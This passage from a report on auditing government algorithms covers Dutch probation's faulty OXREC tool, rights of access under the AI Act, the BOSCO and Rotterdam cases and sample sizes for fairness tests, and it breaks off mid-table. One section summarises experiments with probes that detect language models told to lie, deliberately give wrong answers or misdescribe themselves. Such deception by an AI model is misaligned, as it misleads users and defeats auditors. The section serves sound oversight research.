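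Before the launch, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it considerably overestimated their risk. They scaled everyone's result down by the same factor and kept the numbers derived from Swedish prisoners. That corrected the average but couldn't improve the tool's ability to distinguish people who reoffend from those who don't. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the tool gives a random person who reoffended a higher score than a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. OXREC's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

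Different definitions may have contributed to the drop. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The definitions differed for 11 of the 13 characteristics.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also examined three tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated individual scores, so an audit limited to the code would have passed the tools. However, they found no evidence that anyone had validated two of them on a Dutch population, which means nobody knows how well those two predict reoffending in the Netherlands.

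In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, had warned the service that OXREC's neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The service replied that OXREC did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister replied that the score reflected socio-economic status. Neither explained why a score that reflected socio-economic status could not also act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and allows their use only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. The service had never tested whether the neighbourhood score did so and had itself described the score's effect as minimal, so the score was unlikely to qualify for an exception.

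The inspectorate concluded that using the two characteristics in this way was unlawful. It did not measure whether OXREC produced worse errors for people with a migration background, which would have required data on real cases. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the responsible state secretary said that the service would remove characteristics only if they led to unjustified distinctions.

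The inspectors told the service their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but went on using OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) explained that officers needed new working arrangements before they could stop using it. During the pause, they assess risk without OXREC and have colleagues check their advice. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service will verify all of the software before using the tool again. Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

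Nobody can establish how many people received a different sentence because of the faults. The ministry argues that probation advice always rests on human judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people being punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate, but this is weak evidence that none exist, since the effect cannot be traced. Probation officers' conclusions matched OXREC's in 78% of cases. Their training material told them their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss, and the software showed them the score just before asking for their conclusion.

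### Would queries alone have found the faults?

The researchers had published OXREC's formulas and parameters, so an auditor could have calculated the correct result for an invented person and compared it with the software's output. A few queries would have revealed a discrepancy caused by the swap. If the auditor had then tried the other formula, the results would have matched for people who did not misuse drugs, apart from the effect of the two missing characteristics.

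The wrong number for drug misuse is harder to notice. OXREC is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting when an event will happen. In such a model, the probability of reoffending within a given period is

P = 1 − S^exp(x)

where x is the total of the numbers for a person's characteristics, and S is the probability that someone with a total of 0 does not reoffend in that period. Suppose a person who does not misuse drugs has a 36% risk. Leaving aside the Dutch adjustment, drug misuse would raise it to 55% with the correct number and to 53% with the wrong one. Both look plausible, and only an auditor with the published figures would know which to expect.

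Without the published research, queries would probably have revealed none of the faults. The software rated prisoners as lower risk than the intended formula did, but an auditor with nothing to compare it with could have taken the lower rating for a genuine finding about prisoners.

Even an auditor who had the research would have missed the second fault. The software wrongly treated people who had served less than six months as non-prisoners, but because of the swap it then applied the formula for prisoners, which was the right one. Queries about this group would therefore not have revealed either error, and correcting only the swap would have given the group the wrong formula. The inspectors could see both faults because they had the code.

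Google's claim therefore does not hold in this case, although testing inputs and outputs would have been a good start. This testing would have cost little, but nobody did it for seven years. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch the errors, yet judged it transparent about its use of the tools. Publishing a formula does not show whether the software follows it, so an auditor should always recalculate a sample of results independently.

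### Experiments on the value of deeper access

OXREC is a single case and a simple formula. Goyal and colleagues measured more systematically how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers to carry out one audit task. They varied what the probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

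The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps, using artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. The probe received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The figures are optimistic because they come from the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor has only one attempt.

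In the second task, the probe had to tell manipulated answers from honest ones. The researchers trained 1,500 small models and imagined a dishonest developer who, when asked about one person, returns the model's response for someone else. They chose a similar person for whom the model gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces intermediate values. The researchers revealed these values step by step, starting with the layers nearest the output. They measured the probe's success by its AUC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

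| What the probe could see | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| The prediction only | about 0.50 |
| Also the raw score behind the prediction | 0.08 higher |
| Also the layer nearest the output | a further 0.06 higher |
| Also the middle layer | almost no change |
| Also the layer nearest the input | a further 0.05 higher |

With predictions alone, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. With more access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. Even with every layer, its average score was only about 0.69, so it would still rank nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order. Access to internal values makes this kind of cheating easier to detect, but an auditor could not rely on it alone.

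In the third task, the probe had to recognise lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used about 5,000 recorded exchanges in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly.

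Adding the layer nearest the output raised the average AUC by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not fully replace this access. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges but no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 exchanges and one layer, and 0.98 with both the larger dataset and layer access. The benefit also varied between models. From the text of the answers alone, the probe reached 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model may not suit another.

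These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on models that denied knowing something when a user had stated a harmful purpose, deliberately chose a different answer from their usual one, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe was trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds, and in some cases it was close to 0.5. Extra data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had become too specialised. An auditor who tested a benefits agency's chatbot with such a probe could not treat a clean result as evidence that the chatbot never misleads claimants.

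The experiments have other limits. The first two tasks used small models and artificial data, far from the conditions in a real agency. All three tasks gave the probe many examples with known answers, which auditors often lack. Goyal and colleagues also note that a different method might achieve more with the same access. The exact numbers are therefore a poor basis for a legal threshold. The difference between the first two tasks is more useful because it follows from the questions they pose. Auditors can detect a gap in outputs by examining the outputs, but they can't detect a well-chosen false answer that way.

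### Matching access to the audit question

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective, and that an auditor can sometimes substitute one for another. If the supplier of the benefits model refused to reveal the model's parameters, an auditor comparing flag rates could accept more queries instead. That substitution would not help detect false answers like those in the second experiment, where no number of predictions helped.

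Applied to the benefits model, a standard could set minimum access along these lines:

| Audit question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Does the model flag some groups more often than others? | Queries on enough suitable cases |
| Does it flag honest claimants of one nationality more often? | Queries, plus the results of investigations |
| Does the software follow its specification? | The specification, the code and queries |
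| Does the model suit today's claimants? | Details of the training data, plus recent cases with known results |
| Do investigators rely on the scores too much? | Instructions, case records and interviews |
| Are the answers given to the auditor genuine? | Internal values, plus records of real decisions to compare with the answers |

Giving auditors more access carries risks. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, training files contain personal data, and claimants who learned the parameters could try to avoid a flag. These are reasons to control how auditors handle the material, for example by having them work on the agency's premises, but not to deny them the access they need to answer the audit's question. These concerns also matter little for a tool like OXREC, whose formula was already public. Whether auditors can insist on access depends on their legal powers.

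Auditors who get only the access needed to answer a set question will miss some faults, because they can't always know in advance what to ask. The Dutch inspectors found the two swapped formulas without being asked to look for them, because their remit covered technical robustness in general and they had the code. A standard should therefore let auditors request deeper access whenever a result looks odd, and require some examination of the code in every audit of a high-risk system.

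Audit reports should also state what access the auditor had, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting any result. "We found no errors" means much less from an auditor who only submitted 500 queries than from one who also read the code and recalculated the scores.

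## Legal rights to obtain code, models and data

Auditors need a legal right to the access their audits require. When the auditor general asks to see the benefits model, the agency may reply that it only receives scores and that the supplier keeps the model on its own servers. The supplier may reply that it has no obligation to the auditor general. Whether the audit can go ahead then depends on the auditor's statutory powers and the agency's contract with the supplier. Journalists and campaign groups have no such powers or contracts, so they use freedom of information laws, the courts and their own tests.

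### The powers of public auditors

INTOSAI's Lima Declaration calls for supreme audit institutions to have access to all records relating to financial management, and to be able to request any information they consider necessary. National laws usually limit these powers. In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 entitles the head of the National Audit Office to see any document they reasonably need to examine a public body's value for money, and to demand explanations from whoever holds it. But this right covers only documents in the body's custody or under its control. If the benefits agency were British, auditors could use the Act to read its contract, case files and records of scores, but they could use it to get the supplier's code only if the agency held a copy or could insist on one.

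US law gives auditors more access to suppliers' records. GAO can demand records from federal agencies and sue those that refuse. Most large federal contracts that are negotiated rather than awarded by sealed bid must also let GAO examine any contractor records that directly pertain to the contract. The contractor does not have to create records that it would not normally keep, so GAO cannot use this power to obtain results from tests that were never run. A supplier that sells one model to many customers could also argue that the model's parameters don't directly pertain to any single contract.

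Both laws were written when the evidence was mainly documents. A modern audit law should name code, parameters, training data and logs, and apply to suppliers and their subcontractors as well as agencies. It should also entitle auditors to run the system.

### What regulators can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing (European Commission, *Article 74*, text as of 27 July 2026). The authorities may see only what is relevant and necessary for their tasks. Where appropriate, they can connect remotely, subject to security safeguards.

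Source code is harder to get. The authority must submit a reasoned request, and both of these conditions must hold:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

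Suppose claimants complain that the benefits model singles out one nationality. The authority would first obtain the training data and documentation and test the model. If it found a difference that neither the data nor the documents explained, it could describe the gap and ask for the code. If its tests found nothing unusual, it would struggle to justify a request, even though some faults show up only in the code, like OXREC's treatment of prisoners who had served less than six months. The first condition also excludes some questions that matter to public auditors, such as whether an agency got value for money.

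Neither rule in Article 74 mentions a model's parameters, although for a neural network they matter more than the code. Annex VII of the Act mentions them, but it covers assessments by notified bodies, which most public algorithms never undergo. Authorities also have powers under general EU product law, including unannounced inspections and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions). Article 74 allows them to use both powers remotely.

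Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a narrower right. Under the original wording in Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024), they can request any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. The European Commission then proposed making them go through the market surveillance authority. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) objected in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, warning that an intermediary could cause delays and refusals while a body is still gathering information. An equality body investigating the benefits agency could lose months to such delays. Its investigation could also suffer if the authority had previously found nothing wrong with the model and did not want its judgement questioned.

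The value to auditors of a right to documentation depends on what the documentation contains. The 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by European digital rights groups, argues that the amendments weaken the Act's safeguards before they apply. Simpler forms could help small suppliers comply, but auditors will have less information if the forms leave out how the supplier tested its model.

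None of these articles gives rights to supreme audit institutions, which have to rely on national audit law and, where that law does not cover the supplier, on the agency's contract with the supplier.

### Audit clauses in contracts

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can make access a condition of the tender, so that every bidder includes the cost in its price. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which experts updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support, provide wording for this. The full version, for high-risk systems, obliges the supplier to cooperate with audits by the agency or an independent auditor it appoints. There is a lighter version for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and are only an attachment to a contract, so the agency still has to settle matters such as price and liability.

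The US rules concentrate on what agencies need to manage a system. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to cover data rights, intellectual property and dependence on a single supplier in their AI contracts, and to make sure they can test and monitor what they buy. These terms help auditors indirectly, because an agency that can test a system can share the results with them. For large language models, however, an executive order of July 2025 calls for guidance that avoids, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose parameters, and lets them provide documents such as specifications and evaluations instead. Auditors of a federal chatbot may therefore find that the agency has extensive documentation of the model but no right to inspect the model itself.

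A clause that merely says "the supplier will cooperate with audits" leaves a lot to argue about. For the benefits model, the contract should say:

- who may inspect the model, including the auditor general and any experts the auditor brings in
- what they may see and run, including the deployed version, meaning the exact code, parameters, settings and thresholds that produce real decisions
- how long the supplier must keep old versions and logs, and how quickly it must produce them
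- that the same duties apply to subcontractors and continue after the contract ends
- that the supplier may point out confidential details in a draft report but may not veto its findings

If the contract lacks an access clause, the agency can ask the supplier to add one, but the supplier can refuse or charge for it. An agency that depends on the model has little bargaining power until the contract comes up for renewal. Meanwhile, the auditor can examine the agency's own records and compare flag rates, but may have to disclaim an opinion on how the model works. The auditor should also report the missing clause as a finding, because without that access the agency cannot check its own system either.

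Even a good contract does not help if the agency will not use it. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, investigated Fraudcaster, a commercial product that looks for benefit fraud. Some agencies released contracts that required the supplier to deliver validation tests, but when the centre asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary. Either those agencies had paid for tests that they refused to show, or they had never received them, and an auditor with statutory access to their files could find out which.

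### BOSCO and Spain's Supreme Court

Outsiders usually start with freedom of information laws, which let anyone request documents from public bodies but have exceptions for trade secrets, security and privacy. The best-known dispute over these exceptions concerns BOSCO, a program owned by Spain's Ministry for Ecological Transition. Electricity companies use it to check whether applicants qualify as vulnerable consumers for a discount on their bills. The company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no or a notice that it could not complete the check.

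In 2018, Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code, functional description and test cases. The ministry refused. The following year, Spain's Transparency Council ordered it to release everything except the code. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) explains that the functional description and test cases were enough to show that BOSCO's design wrongly excluded people entitled to the discount. Civio wanted the code to check for other errors. Two courts ruled against it and ordered it to pay €3,500 in costs.

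In September 2025, the Supreme Court overturned both rulings. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) deals with the government's objections one by one.

On intellectual property, the court held that the government had to weigh its interest in secrecy against the public's interest in access. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That reason is much weaker for a program that the state wrote for a public task and does not sell. The court added that the ministry could reduce the risk of misuse by setting conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code, a signed promise to use it only for the stated purpose, or a duty of confidentiality.

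The security objection had more evidence behind it. Government experts had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, including tax records and data on victims of gender-based violence. The Supreme Court had to accept the finding that disclosure increased the risk, but pointed out that the same is true of disclosing any source code. If a general risk were enough to refuse access, no citizen could see the code of a public program. The judges also noted that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

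The court rejected the personal data objection because the code contained no applicants' data. It weighed the objections against BOSCO's effect on poor households. The program made decisions without giving reasons, and because it was automated, a single error could affect many people. No independent authority checked that such programs worked properly. In the court's view, a description of how BOSCO was supposed to work could not replace the code, because nobody could use the description to verify that the program followed the law.

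The court said that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so the judgment does not open every public algorithm to inspection. The court also relied heavily on the state's ownership of BOSCO, and a commercial supplier would have a stronger argument from intellectual property. BOSCO translates fixed legal rules into code, so a reader can compare each instruction with the law. The code that trained the benefits model would not show why the model gives one claimant a higher score than another, so a court would also have to order the release of the trained model.

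As of August 2026, Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, listed no findings from the code. The errors Civio has published came from the functional description and test cases. An auditor should therefore request both at the start instead of waiting for the end of a dispute over code, which in this case took almost seven years.

### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

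Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, got much further with a more complicated system. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. The model, which the city had built with the consultancy Accenture, processed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. Each tree applied a series of tests to a person's data, and together the trees produced a score between 0 and 1.

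The journalists made more than 100 records requests across Europe, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), and had to pay fees in countries such as Ireland. Rotterdam was the most forthcoming, but even there they needed almost two years. According to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the city first released code and documents but withheld the model file, which calculates the scores, arguing that fraudsters could use it to cheat. At one point, the city agreed to let the journalists test the real data on an offline computer in its own building, then backed out. It agreed to hand over the file days after an appeal hearing in September 2022.

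The city released the training data by accident. It sent the journalists charts that summarised each input, and they found that the same file held the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. They decided that the public interest justified analysing the data, stored it securely and planned to delete it after publication.

| Material | How the journalists got it | What it made possible |
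|---|---|---|
| Training code, list of inputs and internal evaluations | Records request | Seeing that the inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud |
| Model file | A year of appeals and negotiation | Changing one characteristic at a time and measuring the effect on the score |
| Training data | The city's mistake | Testing realistic people, and checking whom the data left out |
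| Results of past fraud investigations | The city refused | Nothing, so nobody outside could compare error rates between groups |

For the main experiment in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top 10% of the original data. With everything else unchanged, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. It flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. In the journalists' profiles that combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

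The model file also allowed the journalists to test why parents scored high. Parents appeared among the high scores almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists set the number of children to one for everyone and changed nothing else, the ratio was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. Someone with only a list of scores could easily have attributed the gap to parenthood itself.

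The training data contained just 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was the model's most important input, so its harshest ratings went to the group for which it had the least data. The code also included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed it had not used the script. The city said it had suspended the model because other internal checks had found bias that it could not remove.

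The experiment showed that the model treated otherwise identical men and women differently. The Pulitzer Center account says that the investigation proved ethnic and gender discrimination, but without the results of past investigations, Braun and colleagues could not tell whether women with a given score were more or less likely to have committed fraud than men with the same score. The data also exaggerated fraud, since about half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. An auditor with statutory powers could have obtained the missing results and settled whether fraud rates differed between men and women with the same score.

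### When courts and records laws do not help

Rotterdam and BOSCO are exceptions. In Connecticut, a researcher asked for the data and code behind the algorithms that allocate school places in Hartford. Inside Investigator reports that the education department claimed the data on how the algorithm weighted applications was exempt from release as a trade secret, and that a court found it exempt for a different reason, because litigation was pending. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Feathers reports that ten years after its launch, the victims' lawyers still did not fully understand how it worked. A 2021 bill to have an independent expert audit its code never got out of committee.

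People who face a decision in court sometimes have a stronger claim, because they need the evidence to defend themselves. A federal judge unsealed the source code of a DNA analysis program that New York City's crime lab had used in criminal cases. The lab did not oppose the request and had already begun using a newer tool, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. Suppliers of systems still in use are likely to resist harder. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that prosecutors must disclose details of facial recognition tools in criminal cases. When the state's Supreme Court heard arguments on disclosure in March 2026, several justices questioned whether that ruling had gone too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Justices Mull Limit of AI Source Code Disclosure in Discovery* (2026).

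Lawsuits also come too late to prevent harm. A defendant can challenge a face match only after an arrest, and an applicant refused the electricity discount may have gone years without it. Public auditors can examine a system before anyone has a reason to sue.

### Testing without the agency's cooperation

An outsider who gets no documents can still study a system's effects. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* explains how, from choosing a system and mapping the people it affects to collecting and analysing data. Eticas has done such audits itself, and its methods include automatically collecting published outputs, creating fake user accounts ("sock puppets"), asking real users to contribute their results, and interviewing affected people. Eticas also recommends looking for groups that earlier studies ignored. For example, in an audit of facial recognition in insurance,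 it found that nobody had tested how well the technology worked for people with visible disabilities.

Eticas could not get the database it wanted for its audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of gender-based violence. It instead used a public record of homicide victims and worked with a victims' organisation to reach women whom the system had assessed. Auditors can find serious failures with such evidence, but they cannot use it to establish how often the system is wrong, because homicide victims are a small and unusual group. Eticas says that such audits are not meant to assess a whole system conclusively.

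Outsiders can test a system much more effectively when it applies fixed legal rules. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) presents a method for checking websites that tell people whether they qualify for benefits. The researchers translate eligibility rules from statutes and policy manuals into a formal model, submit a large set of realistic households to the website and compare its answers with the model's. The method needs no access to code, but it works only for rules that have a single interpretation. It would suit a program like BOSCO if outsiders could submit test cases, but it would not suit the benefits agency's fraud model, because no statute sets the score a claim should get.

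Outside auditors also take legal risks. The Eticas guide tells them to check the law where they work and, for websites and apps, the terms of service. A company may close fake accounts or sue over automated data collection. The risk can be greater with public algorithms, because submitting an invented benefit claim to see how the model scores it might be fraud. Auditors who collect personal data from victims must also comply with data protection law. An agency could remove most of these risks by offering a test version that accepts invented cases and never pays out.

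People can also request their own records. In Rotterdam, welfare recipients used EU data protection law to ask for their risk scores and the data behind them, which helped the journalists find people the model had selected. But recipients have to know that a model scored them, and a few dozen volunteers are unlikely to represent everyone affected.

### Objections to giving auditors access

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting work that competitors could copy. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act protects that interest by giving sensitive information to fewer people, under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets a summary. *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute) extends that duty to everyone involved in applying the Act and specifically protects source code. US courts have long handled code in a similar way.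 *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (Nixon Peabody, 2025) describes how a court kept Alaska Airlines' code confidential and barred the other side's in-house lawyers from seeing it.

For the benefits model, the auditor and a named statistician could work in a secure room at the supplier's offices, on a computer with the full model but no internet connection. They would need to be able to run their own tests. They could take away their results and short extracts of code that support a finding, after the supplier had checked the extracts for secrets.

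This arrangement does not settle what counts as a secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may claim protection for basic functions and so obstruct the Act's transparency rules. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may hesitate to publish even a basic list of inputs, such as age and income. A judge or an independent official should decide such disputes quickly, and the supplier should have to justify each claim of secrecy separately.

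Security concerns justify controlling copies of the code more than they justify refusing inspection. An agency can remove passwords and network addresses from the code it shares, and auditors can report weaknesses privately so that the agency can fix them before publication. Police and border systems are harder cases because their code may reveal what investigators look for. Spain's Supreme Court stressed that BOSCO performed one narrow task, and it might have decided differently about a system like iTrechter. For such systems, auditors with security clearance may be the only outsiders who see the code, so the public has to trust that they are independent.

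Personal data require the most care because auditors often need the most sensitive fields, such as nationality or disability, to test for discrimination. The auditor can run the tests inside the agency and take out only totals. Rotterdam's withdrawn offer would have worked this way, and if it had included the results of past investigations, the journalists could have compared errors between groups without removing any records. The city refused access and then leaked the data in a chart. Totals can still identify people in very small groups, so the auditor may have to combine groups or withhold a figure, which may leave the smallest minorities with the least protection.

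Some agencies offer synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. They are useful for trying out a test but may not reproduce the mistakes and gaps in the real records. Rotterdam at one point agreed to provide synthetic data so that the journalists could train a similar model. An audit of that model would not have shown how the model the city used treated people.

Audits take up suppliers' staff time, which small companies may find harder to spare than large ones. Agencies can reduce this burden by using the same clauses in every contract, sharing one inspection between all the public bodies that use a product, and limiting routine audits to fixed intervals unless there are signs of a problem. The supplier should pay for a repeat inspection if the first one finds serious faults. An agency can refuse to buy from a company that rejects these terms, but only if another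 supplier offers a product that meets its needs.

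## Testing on cases that represent the people affected

An auditor with full access to the benefits model still has to decide which claims to run through it. Suppose the agency offers 1,000 claims from its head office, where most people apply online and staff correct incomplete forms the same day. The model may make few mistakes on these claims but many on claims from a rural office, where older people apply on paper and leave half the income fields blank. The result would be accurate for the head office, but anyone who applied it to the whole country would underestimate how often the model makes mistakes.

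### What a test has to match

Test cases should come from the population the system serves now. OXREC did not meet this standard because its numbers came from Swedish prisoners of the 2000s. Test cases should also match the quality of the system's usual inputs, which means incomplete forms for the benefits model and blurred doorbell-camera pictures for a face-matching system.

The auditor also has to test at the threshold the agency uses. If the agency flags every claim that scores above 0.7 and the auditor tests at 0.8, the test will show fewer false alarms than claimants experience.

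A full test includes the staff who act on the model's output, because their response can limit or add to the harm from a mistaken flag. An investigator might spot the mistake within minutes or treat every flag as proof. An auditor who tests only the model can't tell which is typical of the agency.

### False positives and gaps between groups

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags. If 2% of the benefits agency's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, 98,000 are honest, and 1,700 of the model's 2,000 flags were on honest claims. The false positive rate is then 1,700 ÷ 98,000, or about 1.7%, while the share of flags that were wrong is 1,700 ÷ 2,000, or 85%. The agency could correctly quote the first figure and its critics the second, so the audit criteria have to specify which measure to use.

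A gap is the difference between two groups' rates. If the model flags 1% of honest claimants of one nationality and 3% of another, the gap is two percentage points and the ratio is three. Auditors should report the gap, the ratio and the two rates, because a ratio can look alarming when both rates are tiny.

### How many cases are enough

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

n = z²p(1−p)/e²

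where p is the error rate the auditor expects, e is the margin of error they will accept, and z depends on the level of confidence. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the auditor drew many samples of this size, about 95% of them would give a rate within the margin of the true one.

To estimate a false positive rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02², or about 865 cases. The size of the country makes almost no difference, but all 865 must be honest people from the group being tested. If that group makes up 2% of the caseload, a simple random sample would need about 43,000 cases to include enough of them. Stratified sampling, which samples each group separately, needs only 865 from each. The auditor then weights each group by its real share of the caseload to calculate an overall error rate.

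Comparing two groups takes more cases because both estimates are uncertain. To estimate the difference between them to within two points, the auditor needs about 1,730 cases from each group, twice as many as for estimating one group alone with the same precision.

Rare errors must be measured with a smaller margin of error. The benefits model's false positive rate is only 1.7%, so a margin of two points would be useless. Narrowing it to 0.3 points takes about 7,100 honest claimants per group. Testing combinations of characteristics also takes more cases. Three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, which would need more than 20,000 cases at 865 per combination. The auditor has to decide which combinations matter most.

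Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access did. Running extra claims through a model costs little, but finding out which claimants were honest is expensive.

### When the agency investigates only the people it flags

Most agencies find out whether a model was right only about the people they investigate. The benefits agency found 300 frauds among its 2,000 flagged claims. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, another 1,700 frauds are among the 98,000 claims that nobody examined. The agency's records show none of these, so the model appears to have caught every fraud.

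Such records also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two nationalities each submit 10,000 claims, and 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent. Investigators examine 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 200 from the second, and find 20 frauds in the first and 4 in the second. The records show five times as much fraud in the first group. An auditor who tested a model against these records would wrongly conclude that higher scores for that group were justified.

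The agency can correct this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checks 1,000 of the 98,000, it can expect to find about 17 frauds. Each checked claim represents 98 unflagged claims, so the estimated total is about 1,700 frauds, with a 95% range of roughly 900 to 2,500. To compare nationalities, the agency would need a separate random sample from each. Investigators should not know which claims the model flagged, because they may look harder at those.

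However, about 983 of those 1,000 people are honest and would be investigated only because the agency needs a statistic. The agency can reduce the burden on them by checking existing records first and continuing to pay them during the check. Random selection also doesn't correct biased judgement. Investigators who are harsher on one nationality will be harsher on it in a random sample too, so a second investigator should judge some of the files with the nationality removed.

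### Data on ethnicity and health

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Nationality is not a special category, so auditors can often test for differences by nationality more easily. It is an imperfect substitute for ethnicity, since a citizen whose parents immigrated has the same nationality as the majority.

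Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, which should rule out using Swedish data for Dutch offenders without adjustment. But the article gives no numbers, so until a standard specifies a minimum, a supplier could argue that the 52 people under 27 in Rotterdam's training data were sufficient. The article also covers the provider's data and does not specify how an outside auditor should draw a sample.

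Under the 2024 text, the Act lets an organisation use sensitive data to address bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Because of the ban on sharing, an outside auditor would need a separate legal basis to see the data, or would have to send tests to the agency and accept totals in return. National audit laws should therefore give public auditors that basis explicitly. They could also let the national statistics office, which often holds such data already, match its data to the agency's cases and release only group totals.

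Auditors can also recruit volunteers who state their own ethnicity and agree to its use, as the UK's measurement institute did when it tested face recognition.

### Live face recognition in London and Cardiff

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NeoFace, the software they used to look for wanted people in crowds. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, walked past police cameras about 4,000 times during five real deployments in the summer of 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs of roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

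Police watchlists were much shorter, at 10,000 images or fewer. A longer list produces more false matches, which makes differences between groups easier to measure. The laboratory then scaled the results down, assuming that the false positive rate rises in proportion to the length of the list.

| Threshold | Walks by people on the list that led to a correct match | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
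|---|---|---|---|---|
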